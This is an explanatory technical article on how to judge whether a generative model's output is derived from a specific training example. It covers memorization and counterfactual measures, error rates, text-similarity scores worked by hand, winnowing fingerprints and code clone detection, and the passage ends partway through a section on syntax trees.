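# Measuring whether a model's output is derived from a specific training example

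## What it means for an output to be derived from a training example

Whether a generative model's output is derived from a particular training example is a question about causes, and similarity between the two is only one piece of evidence. A generative model produces text, code, images or music. Its developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it fits a very large collection of existing work. Some of its output then resembles items in that collection. Newspapers and programmers have sued over such resemblances, privacy researchers treat them as leaks, and anyone who tests a model has to worry that the answers were in its training data. Most tools for comparing an output with a possible source come from work on finding copied code, detecting plagiarism and analyzing melodies for copyright trials, and they measure similarity.

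### One match and three explanations

*Class action against GitHub Copilot* (Corbet, 2022) reports that in November 2022 two unnamed plaintiffs sued GitHub, Microsoft and several companies tied to OpenAI over Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. One of the plaintiffs' examples, in a passage reprinted in HackerNoon's *OpenAI's Codex Works by Obfuscating the Rights of the Code*, is isEven, a small JavaScript function that tests whether a number is even. According to the plaintiffs, Codex's answer came from an exercise in *Eloquent JavaScript*, a textbook by Marijn Haverbeke. The exercise ends with test calls on 50, 75 and −1. Haverbeke gives the expected results for the first two but puts two question marks beside −1 for the reader to fill in, and Codex's output included those question marks.

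The plaintiffs inferred copying, and the question marks are evidence for it, because a programmer writing an evenness test from scratch would have no reason to add them.

Two items can also match because both descend from a common source. Suppose the comparison had been between Codex's output and a student's homework in a public code repository. The two would match just as well, question marks included, even though neither came from the other, because both go back to Haverbeke. This is a realistic possibility for textbook code, since many public repositories contain copies of such exercises, as the plaintiffs note.

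Independent creation means producing something similar to an existing work without drawing on it. It is most likely where a task allows few answers. Copilot gave a different isEven function from Codex's, a single line that checks whether the remainder after dividing by two is zero. The plaintiffs traced this line to another textbook, *Mastering JS* by Valeri Karpov. But in the same passage, which appears in HackerNoon's *Allegations of Copyright Infringement by GitHub Copilot*, they call it much closer to what a human programmer might use. A programmer who had never opened Karpov's book would very probably write the same line, so the match is weak evidence that Copilot derived it from the book.

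Music lawyers have worked with these alternatives for decades. *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* gives the legal definition of "striking similarity" as similarity that only copying can explain, and not coincidence, independent creation or a common source. In that case, a dispute over a Bee Gees song, the plaintiff's expert compared a theme of 35 rhythmic impulses with one of 40 and found 30 identical. According to the court's account, reproduced by GW Law, the expert said that nobody could have written the two songs independently, but declined several times to say that the similarities could only have come from copying. These positions are consistent because arbitrary detail in a match is evidence against independent creation, but two works with a common source can share any amount of it.

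### Memorized, regurgitated, extracted

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "memorization", which people use for three things that Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) separate in *The Files are in the Computer*. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data when it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. *Regurgitation* happens when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* happens when a user sets out to get the copy and succeeds. Every extraction is therefore a regurgitation, and every regurgitation shows that the model had memorized the text, but a model can memorize text without regurgitating it and regurgitate text that no user was trying to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy, since it shows searchers only snippets of an eighth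 of a page and permanently withholds some pages, even though its database contains complete scans.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's main example is the suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Given the opening of a *Times* article on taxi medallions, GPT-4 reproduced the next several paragraphs with small changes. It shortened "its signature yellow cabs" to "its yellow cabs" and dropped one passage. The *Times* alleges regurgitation. Whether this was also extraction depends on why the newspaper chose those prompts, which OpenAI called misuse. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the user's motive does not determine what the model contains, but that the content of the prompt matters. A program that echoes its prompt can "generate" any article without having memorized it. The *Times* examples are evidence of memorization because the output continued with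 text that was not in the prompt.

Regurgitation, in which a model outputs a near-copy of a training example, is narrower than derivation. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it regurgitated a photograph from its training set, slightly shifted and with more grain. DALL·E 3, another image generator, produced pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. Cooper and Grimmelmann count these as generalization because no training image shows that scene, but the model could hardly have produced them without many training images of Darth Vader. Similarly, a program may be derived entirely from one source file but match very little of it letter for letter because every variable has been renamed.

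### Neighboring questions

Membership inference tries to determine, by querying a model, whether a particular example was in its training set (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*). A positive result does not show that any given output was derived from the example, since most training examples leave no visible mark on most outputs. The tests also do not reliably identify the example. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often label close neighbors of a training item as training items too, so they can identify a memorized group but not which member of the group the developers used. Searching a training set for the most likely source of an output has a similar limit. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), who built such a search tool for code, state in *Efficient and Scalable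 Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* that it does not establish that a similarity results from memorization.

Whether an output is lawful is a separate question. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model may reproduce a memorized alphabetical list of the fifty US states, or all of *To the Lighthouse*, which is in the public domain, without infringing. The Darth Vader pictures might infringe although no model memorized them. The length of the copied text doesn't settle the question either. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one court that found the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe, and another that refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". Copyright law has its own tests of access and substantial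 similarity. Plagiarism depends on attribution and context, so a properly credited copy is derived but not plagiarized.

### With the example and without it

The cleanest way to say what derivation is compares two models. Train one on a data set that includes the example x, and the other in the same way on the same data minus x. Give both the same prompt, and take the probability that each produces a certain output y. If y is derived from x, the model whose data included x is much more likely to produce it. A single number expresses this:

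log [ P(y, trained with x) / P(y, trained without x) ]

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper on image generators, uses a quantity of this kind for the case where y is the training example itself. If the model produces y with probability 0.30 when trained with x and 0.29 when trained without it, the logarithm of the ratio is close to zero, and x made almost no difference, even if y matches x exactly. If the probabilities are instead one in a hundred and one in a million, the model rarely produces y, but when it does, x is almost certainly the reason.

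*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives an example of the near-zero case. A language model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", and that exact sentence may well be in its training data. But "John Doe" would remain a likely continuation if the sentence were deleted, because the name is a common placeholder in English.

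*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version of this idea that language-model researchers use. Instead of the probability of an output, it measures how accurately a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) of x. Zhang and colleagues average this accuracy over many models whose randomly chosen training data included x, then subtract the average over models whose data omitted it. They use averages because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. As *TRAP* (2026) points out, everything a model would learn about x from the rest of the data, including how to do the task, appears in both averages and cancels. Zhang and colleagues also measure how much including x in the training data changes predictions on a different text. They call this counterfactual influence,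 and it is closer to the measure needed in a dispute over a particular output.

For a released model, researchers can observe performance after training on x, but not what performance would have been without it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the language of causal inference and calls this unobserved performance counterfactual. Researchers can estimate it by training reference models, which takes a lot of compute. Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no training. They compare how likely a continuation is after its own opening words with how likely it is, on average, after unrelated openings drawn from the training data. On the training data of two families of released models, LLaMA and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods labeled memorized failed this stricter test.

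### When the example has copies

The comparison has a serious defect when the training data contains many copies of a text. With a thousand copies, deleting one changes almost nothing, so each copy's score is near zero, but deleting all of them makes the output disappear. Under the definition, the output is not derived from any one copy, even though it is clearly derived from the content they share.

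Zhang and colleagues intended their score to behave this way because they wanted to set commonplace text aside. In their data, a news item in unusual all-capital text scored 0.65, while formulaic articles about new stock options, near-duplicates except for the company and the figures, scored about 0.04. This behavior is unhelpful for someone asking whether a model can reproduce a widely reposted newspaper story.

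In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences. When they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, it still completed about 1%. For every remaining sequence whose origin they looked up, the original data held near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Under the strict filter, the remaining sequences shifted toward patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the passage. So most of the 40% came from near-duplicates left in the data, while much of the last 1% looks like independent creation.

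The workable definition is therefore that an output is derived from an example if the model would have been much less likely to produce it had the example and its copies been absent from training. This leaves open what counts as a copy. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) fixes a passage length and a tolerance for small edits, and treats anything within the tolerance as the same item. Any such rule can be deliberately evaded. Liu and colleagues took a text that the models had not been trained on, made many versions of it with half the tokens replaced at random, and trained the models further on those versions. Even the smallest model then completed the original word for word, although a search of the added data for matching runs of tokens would have found none.

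Deleting too much is the opposite error. Removing every function that tests for evenness, including those that thousands of programmers wrote independently, may stop a model from producing Copilot's one-line isEven, but that would not show that the line derives from Karpov's book. The deletion should cover only the example and whatever descends from it, leaving other people's independent work in place. For a small experiment, Tiwari and colleagues defined the deletion very narrowly. They would remove the exact sentence "I live in the United States of America" and keep every other mention of the country.

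Widening the definition also has a drawback. Evidence about content can support the claim that a model reproduces a certain article, but it cannot show whether the article came from the newspaper's own site or from a repost.

### What a measure has to do

A similarity score compares two texts without examining the model that may have produced one of them, so it can be high even when the output wasn't derived from the training example. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat passages they gave it. It repeated training passages and new ones equally well, so a perfect match was not evidence that the output was derived from training data. A stricter method counts a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can elicit it, and its inventors demonstrated it on a famous quote by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got the same result from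 the same kind of model with a quote by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have memorized because its training had ended long before.

Image measures can also give false positives. One established test checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than new real images do. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, ran it on 24 generators that reproduce essentially nothing, and it flagged ten. The test flagged them because a generator that sticks to typical images produces outputs close to every real image, whether or not that image was in training.

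The remedy in both cases is to run the same measure on items that cannot be copies, which gives its false positive rate. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so guessing accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. False positives can make up a larger share of the matches in code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports near-verbatim completion rates of 1.6% for a model trained on a set of Python functions and 1.2% for a reference model.

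These comparison items have to be new and resemble the suspect items in source, format and length. Newness can be hard to ensure because new works may quote old text. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the new book to compare with *The Hunger Games*, and found that it repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

Comparison items also help justify the choice of threshold. If k of N comparison items score at least as high as the suspect, the chance of a false alarm is at most (k + 1)/(N + 1), provided the suspect, if it is not a copy, is like one more draw from the same pool. With 99 comparison items, this bound cannot go below 1%. The right threshold depends on the material, so a round number taken from another study lacks this justification. In the Wikipedia experiment, a ten-token passage needed a probability above 0.95 to count, while for a 50-token passage about nine in a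 million was enough.

### Error rates, base rates and AUC

A detector's true positive rate is the share of real copies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-copies it flags. The probability that a flagged output is a real copy depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of real copies among the outputs tested.

How often the ten-token Wikipedia test's flags are wrong depends on how many of the passages come from the training data. In a set of 10,000 passages, half of them from training, the test would flag about 377 training passages and 92 others, so one flag in five would be wrong. If only one passage in a hundred came from training, the same test would flag seven or eight training passages and about 182 others, and 96% of its flags would be wrong. Rezaei and Liu (2020) pointed out in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that published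 results for membership tests often left out the false alarms, even though in practice most candidates were never in the training set. Statisticians call the expected share of wrong flags the false discovery rate, and Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) designed a method in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* to hold it below a chosen level.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real copy scores higher than a randomly chosen non-copy, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is guessing. AUC is convenient but can mislead, because two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently when false alarms must be rare. Suppose one detector scores half of all copies above every non-copy and scores the other half no differently from non-copies. Its AUC is 0.75.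 A second detector could have the same AUC by scoring copies slightly higher on the whole, with the scores of copies and non-copies forming overlapping bell curves of equal width. If only one non-copy in a thousand may be falsely flagged, the first detector catches 50% of copies and the second catches fewer than 2%, so only the first is useful for an accusation of copying. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Most of the earlier membership tests they examined did poorly by that standard.

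## Matching text: common substrings, n-grams and fingerprints

Measuring a detector's error rates requires a score, which for text usually comes from counting shared words or characters. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for keeping language models from reproducing copyrighted novels and scored copying in six ways: the longest common substring in words, the same in characters, the accumulated length of common substrings, the share of outputs with a ROUGE-1 score above 0.4, the same share for ROUGE-L, and the MinHash similarity of three-word shingles. Other researchers add BLEU and edit distance.

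Source: The old harbor master locked the gate at dusk and walked slowly home.

Output: The old harbor master slowly shut the gate at dusk and walked home.

Each sentence has 13 words. The output has "shut" in place of "locked", and "slowly" has moved forward. Before comparing, programs usually convert both texts to lower case and drop the punctuation.

### The measures, worked by hand

The *longest common substring* is the longest unbroken run that occurs in both texts. Here it is "the gate at dusk and walked", which is six words, or 29 characters counting the spaces between words and the one at each end.

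*Accumulated common substrings* adds up the lengths of all separate shared runs that meet a minimum length, which He and colleagues set at six words. The pair scores 6. Its other long run, "the old harbor master", has only four words and is not counted. Researchers use similar totals to estimate how much of a book a model can reproduce.

The *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For this pair it has 11 words: "the old harbor master", then "the gate at dusk and walked", then "home". ROUGE-L, a score researchers first used to grade automatic summaries, expresses this length as a proportion. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) divides by the length of the source, giving 11/13, or 0.85. He et al. use F1, the harmonic mean of that figure and the proportion of the output that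 the subsequence covers. The two versions agree here because the sentences are equally long. When the source is short and the output is very long, the output may contain many of the source's words in the right order by accident. Dividing by the source length alone then gives a high score, while F1 stays low.

"LCS" can mean either longest common substring or longest common subsequence. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) lists LCS as a measure of exact matching but defines it as the longest common subsequence. He and colleagues, who took their measures partly from that paper, define it as the longest common substring. In the harbor master example, the subsequence length is 11 and the substring length is 6, so LCS figures from different papers may not be comparable.

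*ROUGE-1* counts shared single words in any order. The sentences share 12 of their 13 words, differing only in "locked" and "shut", so the score is 0.92. Common words inflate the score. "The young ship captain opened the door at noon and ran quickly inside" describes a different event, but it shares "the" twice, "at" and "and" with the source, which gives 4/13, or 0.31. Its ROUGE-L score is also 0.31, so a threshold of 0.4 is not far above what two sentences with the same grammar can reach.

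*BLEU* uses longer runs as well as single words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, designed it in 2002 as a quick and cheap substitute for human graders of machine translation. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where p1 is the fraction of the output's single words that also occur in the reference text, p2 is the fraction of its two-word runs, and so on up to four. The counts are clipped, so an output that repeats "the" ten times gets credit for only as many as the reference contains. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference, and here it is 1. The harbor master's output has 12 of 13 words in common with the source, 8 of 12 pairs, 6 of 11 triples and 4 of 10 runs of four, and the formula gives 0.61.

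*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Programs usually count characters, but words are easier to count by hand. Three word edits are enough here: inserting "slowly", deleting the later "slowly", and changing "locked" to "shut". Moving one word therefore takes two edits. Dividing the three edits by the 13 words gives a normalized distance of 0.23, where 0 means identical.

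*Shingles* are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) defines the resemblance of two documents as the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either, a ratio also known as Jaccard similarity. Each sentence has 11 three-word shingles, and they share 6, so 16 occur in at least one of them and the resemblance is 6/16, or 0.375. With shingles of one, two, three and four words, the same pair scores 0.85, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.25. The score falls as shingles get longer because changing one word changes every shingle that contains it.

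Broder also defined containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number in one document only. It works well for a case like a paragraph copied into a book, where the paragraph's containment in the book is 1 but the resemblance of the two is close to zero.

*MinHash* estimates resemblance without comparing full texts. If the 16 distinct shingles are put in random order, each of the first few has a 6/16 chance of being one of the 6 shared ones. That probability is exactly the resemblance, so the fraction of the first few that are shared estimates it. In practice, a hash function sets the order by turning each shingle into a number that looks random, and MinHash stores only each document's smallest hashes as a sketch. For example, if the source's four smallest hashes are 3, 5, 11 and 14 and the output's are 5, 8, 11 and 20, the four smallest overall are 3, 5, 8 and 11. Two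 of these, 5 and 11, are in both sketches, so the estimate is 2/4.

The true value is 0.375, and the estimate is off because the sketch is so small. For long documents, Broder considered 100 hashes reasonable and 200 more than enough. At a resemblance of 0.375, 100 hashes give a standard error of about 0.05. A sketch takes 300 to 800 bytes, regardless of document length.

### Changes that hide a copy and texts that look like one

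| Measure | Score for the pair | A change that hides a copy | An innocent text that scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest common substring | 6 words | Replace every fifth word, so that no run exceeds four | Two news reports quoting the same sentence of a speech |
| Accumulated common substrings | 6 words | Replace every sixth word, so that no run reaches the minimum | Two contracts assembled from the same standard clauses |
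| ROUGE-L | 0.85 | Put the sentences in reverse order | Two weather forecasts written to one template |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.92 | Replace the nouns and verbs with synonyms | Two independent accounts of one football match |
| BLEU | 0.61 | Replace every fourth word, which makes p4 and the whole score zero | Two people's translations of the same sentence |
| Normalized edit distance | 0.23 (low means similar) | Swap the two halves of the text | Two form letters that differ in name and date |
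| Jaccard similarity of three-word shingles, or its MinHash estimate | 0.38 | Replace every third word | Two pages of one website with the same menu and legal notice |

Scattered edits and reordering affect different measures. If someone replaces every third word of a copied text, shingle similarity and BLEU fall to zero, but ROUGE-L is still about 0.67 because two thirds of the words remain in their original order. If someone reverses the order of the sentences, ROUGE-L drops sharply, but almost every shingle survives, except those that span two sentences. This is a good reason to report several measures, as He and colleagues do. Reporting several measures doesn't help with thorough paraphrase or translation, which bring all of these scores close to zero even when the writer worked directly from the source.

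### Winnowing

All of these comparisons except MinHash need both texts in full, and often nobody knows which document an output might match. As Broder pointed out, edit distance is too slow for comparing the output with every document in a large collection. MinHash sketches are fast but find only documents that are similar overall, since the smallest 100 hashes of a book will probably include none from a particular paragraph.

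An index of fingerprints can find partial copies. A program hashes every run of k characters, called a k-gram, and stores some of the hashes, with their positions, as fingerprints. Storing every fiftieth hash fails because inserting one character at the start of a document shifts all the later positions. An older method kept every hash divisible by some number p. This tolerates insertions, but long stretches may contain no such hash. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, tried it with p = 50 on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters without a fingerprint. The index would have missed any copy within that stretch.

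Their own method, winnowing, keeps the smallest hash in every window of w consecutive hashes. They illustrate it with a line from a 1963 song by the Crystals, "A do run run run, a do run run". Normalizing the line removes capitals, spaces and punctuation and leaves 21 characters:

adorunrunrunadorunrun

With k = 5 there are 17 k-grams, of which the first four are "adoru", "dorun", "orunr" and "runru". For illustration, the paper gives the k-grams made-up hashes. The first eight get 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17 and 98, and the next four get 8, 88, 67 and 39. The last five k-grams are the same as the first five, so their hashes are the same too.

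A window of w = 4 then slides along the list. The first window, 77 74 42 17, selects 17, and the next two select the same 17. The fourth window, 17 98 50 17, contains 17 twice, and ties go to the rightmost value, so it selects the second 17. Two windows later 8 enters and is the smallest value for four windows in a row. The 14 windows produce five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

The line "Fido, run, run!" normalizes to "fidorunrun", which has six k-grams. The last four also occur in the song, so they have the same hashes, 74 42 17 98. If the first two hash to 61 and 25, the three windows are 61 25 74 42, then 25 74 42 17, then 74 42 17 98, and the fingerprints are 25 and 17. Because 17 is also a fingerprint of the song, the program reports a match.

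This match was certain because the two texts share "dorunrun", whose eight characters contain four consecutive k-grams, enough to fill one window. The program chooses a hash based only on the window's contents, so it keeps the same one from both texts. In general, a run of w + k − 1 characters contains w k-grams, so winnowing always detects a shared run of at least that length. A shared run shorter than k contains no complete k-gram, so it can't produce a match. For lengths in between, detection depends on the hashes. "Undo run" shares the five letters "dorun" with the song, but their hash, 74, is not among the song's fingerprints, so the program misses the match.

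The user chooses k and w. A larger k rules out more short coincidental matches, and a larger w makes the index smaller but raises the minimum length at which a match is sure to be found. On random data, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, because neighboring windows usually have the same minimum. In the test on web pages, with k = 50 and w = 100, it kept just under 2% of nearly two billion hashes and was certain to find any shared run of 149 characters or more.

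### What the guarantee covers

Winnowing correctly detects that a call to a dog named Fido shares eight letters in a row with a Crystals lyric, but the caller has not copied the song. Its guarantee covers only the matching text, not whether one text was copied from the other.

Aiken has run MOSS, a plagiarism detector used mostly for programming assignments, since 1997. It uses a version of winnowing. MOSS indexes the fingerprints of all the submissions, looks up each submission in the index, and ranks pairs by how many fingerprints they share. Schleimer and colleagues write that users have never reported a false positive, by which they mean a hash collision, where two different k-grams get the same number. If two students independently write the same loop, MOSS reports a match, but this definition doesn't count it as a false positive. The claim is therefore not evidence of how often MOSS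 flags students who did not copy.

Even the narrower claim depends on the length of the hashes. Schleimer and colleagues used 64-bit hashes for the web pages to avoid accidental collisions. Gurioli and colleagues, whose code search tool uses winnowing to rank candidates, keep only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Two unrelated files with 200 fingerprints each would share about 0.6 fingerprints on average through collisions alone, and somewhat more in practice because winnowing favors small values. This matters little for ranking, but more for a program that treats one shared fingerprint as a finding.

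MOSS also relies on people to say which matches are legitimate. Instructors often hand out code that every solution should contain, and MOSS fingerprints that code separately and discards any match with it. People also choose how to normalize the text before matching. For programs, MOSS can replace every variable name with the same constant, so that renaming variables doesn't hide a copy. JPlag, another detector, compares sequences of syntactic tokens instead of characters.

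### How long a match has to be

Schleimer and colleagues report that each type of document had a value of k at which matches were likely to be copies, while a slightly smaller k produced many obvious false positives. They based this on informal inspection of MOSS results, not on an experiment. They also found that after they replaced all variable names with one constant, raising k by one restored the quality of the matches. Normalized text carries less information per character, so a match in it has to be longer to be equally strong evidence of copying.

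A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold at all. Suppose two people writing independently have produced the same words so far, and let p be the chance that they also choose the same next word. An output of M words and a collection of N words offer M × N pairs of places where a match could start, so the expected number of chance matches of n words is about

M × N × p^n

Suppose each word matches by chance with probability p = 1/4, which is generous for a novel. The expected number of chance matches between a 500-word output and a 100,000-word novel then falls below one at a length of 13 words. For a training set of a trillion words, it falls below one at 25 words. The training set is ten million times larger than the novel, but the match has to be only 12 words longer, because each added word divides the expected number by four.

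The threshold is far higher in predictable text. If p = 0.9, as it might be in a list or a formulaic notice, the expected number of chance matches against the trillion words stays above one until the match is more than 300 words long. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the share of innocent matches fell from 1.84% at ten tokens to 0.04% at fifty. The average fall of about 9% per added token implies a p of about 0.9, so the matches that remained were probably in predictable text. This estimate is imprecise because 0.04% is only two passages out of 5,000.

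He et al. found that overlap not caused by copying is short in ordinary fiction. They gave models passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared up to 100 words of each continuation with the real text. For a small model that they had trained only on openly licensed text, the longest shared run averaged 1.7 words, or 9.5 characters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B it averaged 10.7 words, or 58 characters, and 27% of its continuations had a ROUGE-1 score above 0.4, while none of the small model's did. The small model wrote poorly, and when asked to continue Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, it repeated one sentence about being afraid of the narrator's mother. Poor writing does not explain the gap, though, because a larger model trained on open text wrote nearly as fluently as Llama and its longest shared run averaged only 1.5 words.

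Llama's own continuation of that passage matches the novel for 15 words in a row. They include the names of two Amsterdam churches and the phrase "an inwrought fairy-tale", after which Llama wrote "malevolence" where Tartt has "sense of doom". Nobody would arrive at those words independently. The MIT License, a standard permission notice that many software projects include, is more than 150 words long. If a model's output and a particular project both contain it, the match can't be chance either, but it is no evidence that the model learned the text from that project, because both copies come from the license.

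A match of any length cannot rule out that the output and the training example share a common source, and shared sources are common. Broder's group clustered more than 30 million web documents and found that 12.3 million of them had at least 50% resemblance to another document, including 5.3 million in clusters of identical copies. On 20,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found one 50-character run 3,270 times. The most frequent runs came from menus, legal disclaimers and repetitive strings, so a match on one of them is not evidence that the output was derived from a particular page.

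One remedy is to count how many documents contain each run and give less weight to common runs. Gurioli and colleagues ignore any hash that occurs in more than 0.5% of their files. This removes license texts and stock phrases, but not a passage that one site has copied from another. Of the fingerprints from the 20,000 pages, 14% occurred exactly twice, and an output that matches one of these matches both pages equally well.

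## Matching code: tokens, syntax trees and behavior

Renaming variables can hide a copied program from plain character matching, so researchers who look for duplicated code compare more abstract descriptions of programs. They call two similar pieces of code "clones" and sort them into four types by how the pieces differ.

### Four types on one function

This Python function adds up the positive numbers in a list of prices:

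```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 0:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

The usual definitions are those that Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015) give in *SourcererCC*. A *Type 1* clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments, so adding the comment "skip refunds" above the `if` line makes one. A *Type 2* clone may also have different names and literal values:

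```python
def add_up(items):
    acc = 0
    for x in items:
        if x > 0:
            acc = acc + x
    return acc
```

In a *Type 3* clone, someone has also added, changed or removed statements. This version adds a 20% tax:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 0:
            s = s + p
    s = s * 1.2
    return s
```

A *Type 4* clone, also called a semantic clone, does the same job with different syntax:

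```python
def add_up(items):
    return sum(x for x in items if x > 0)
```

The types do not form a scale of similarity, because the Type 3 version returns different answers from the original despite looking almost identical to it, and the Type 4 version returns the same answers with code that looks different. The boundary between Types 3 and 4 is also vague. As Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) point out in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, the common definition of Type 3 sets no limit on how many statements may change, so nobody can say exactly when a heavily edited copy becomes a Type 4 clone.

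The table compares each version with the original by simplified forms of four methods. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Shared tokens (SourcererCC) | Covering by runs (JPlag) | Tree edit similarity | Same results when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, comment added | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Type 2, renamed | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Type 3, tax added | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 | No |
| Type 4, one line | 0.35 | 0 | 0.17 | Yes |

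### Tokens

SourcererCC, the detector that Sajnani and colleagues built, treats a piece of code as an unordered bag of keywords, names and literal values, and ignores operators. The original function and the renamed version each have 17 such tokens, counting repeats, but they share only seven: `def`, `for`, `in`, `if`, `return` and two zeros. The score is the number of shared tokens divided by the length of the longer piece, here 7/17. The user sets the threshold. At 0.8, the value in the paper's worked example, SourcererCC would accept the version with tax and miss the renamed one. This is a failure, since SourcererCC is meant to detect Types 1 to 3, but a tiny function with every name changed is its worst case. Longer functions are easier to match because they call library methods, whose names a copier has to keep.

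SourcererCC is fast partly because it indexes only a few tokens from each function. Two 17-token functions must share at least 14 tokens to pass the 0.8 threshold, so each can contain at most three that the other lacks. If the program sorts each function's tokens from rarest to most common, the rarest token they share must be among the first four in both lists, because at most three unshared tokens can come before it. The index therefore needs to hold only those four tokens from each function. Sorting by rarity leaves fewer pairs to compare, because few functions share an unusual name, whereas almost all contain `return`. With this method and one other filter, SourcererCC searched 250 million lines of code for clones in four and a half days on a single machine.

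*Finding plagiarisms among a set of programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) describes a tool for finding copied student programs. JPlag translates each program into a sequence of its own abstract tokens, keeping their order but discarding names. The example might become function start, assignment, loop start, condition start, assignment, condition end, loop end, return, function end. The renamed version would give the same nine tokens.

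JPlag then covers one sequence with pieces of the other, using an algorithm called Greedy String Tiling:

1. Find the longest run of tokens that occurs in both sequences and contains no token marked so far.
2. Mark that run in both sequences, so that no later match can use it again.
3. Repeat until no unmarked common run reaches a set minimum length.

The similarity is twice the number of covered tokens divided by the combined length of the two sequences. The version with tax has ten tokens, and its first seven match the original's first seven. The closing "return, function end" also matches, but that run is too short to count if the minimum length is three. The score is therefore 2 × 7 / (9 + 10), or 0.74. The one-line version shares no run of three tokens with the original and scores 0.

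Wise developed the tiling algorithm in *YAP3* after noticing that students shuffle independent pieces of code. Suppose a program consists of a 40-token function followed by a 60-token one, and a student swaps them. A longest common subsequence has to keep the order, so it can match only one of the two functions in full and covers little more than 60 tokens. Tiling can match the runs in any order, so it covers all 100.

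The minimum length protects against accidental matches but makes JPlag useless for very short programs. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students*, a 2024 paper on an online learning platform, reports that JPlag skips any Python program of fewer than 12 tokens, which would exclude the nine-token function above. The paper also reports that JPlag could process all of the solutions for only 5.3% of the platform's tasks.

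Prechelt and colleagues found that JPlag reliably detected more than 90% of 77 plagiarized Java programs, but it does worse when the copying is more heavily disguised. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, sorted plagiarized Java programs into six levels of disguise and measured how well each tool ranked them above non-plagiarized ones. JPlag's AUC was 0.99 when the copier had changed only the layout, 0.96 for renaming, 0.65 when loops and conditions had been replaced by equivalent ones, and 0.51, about the same as guessing, when the copier had rewritten the decision logic. Dolos, a newer tool that combines syntax trees with fingerprints like those used in winnowing, scored higher on the last two, at 0.79 and 0.69.

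### Syntax trees and dependence graphs

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure without the layout. The original function's tree has six nodes if it includes only the larger parts. The function node's children are an assignment, a loop and a return. The loop contains a condition, which contains the second assignment.

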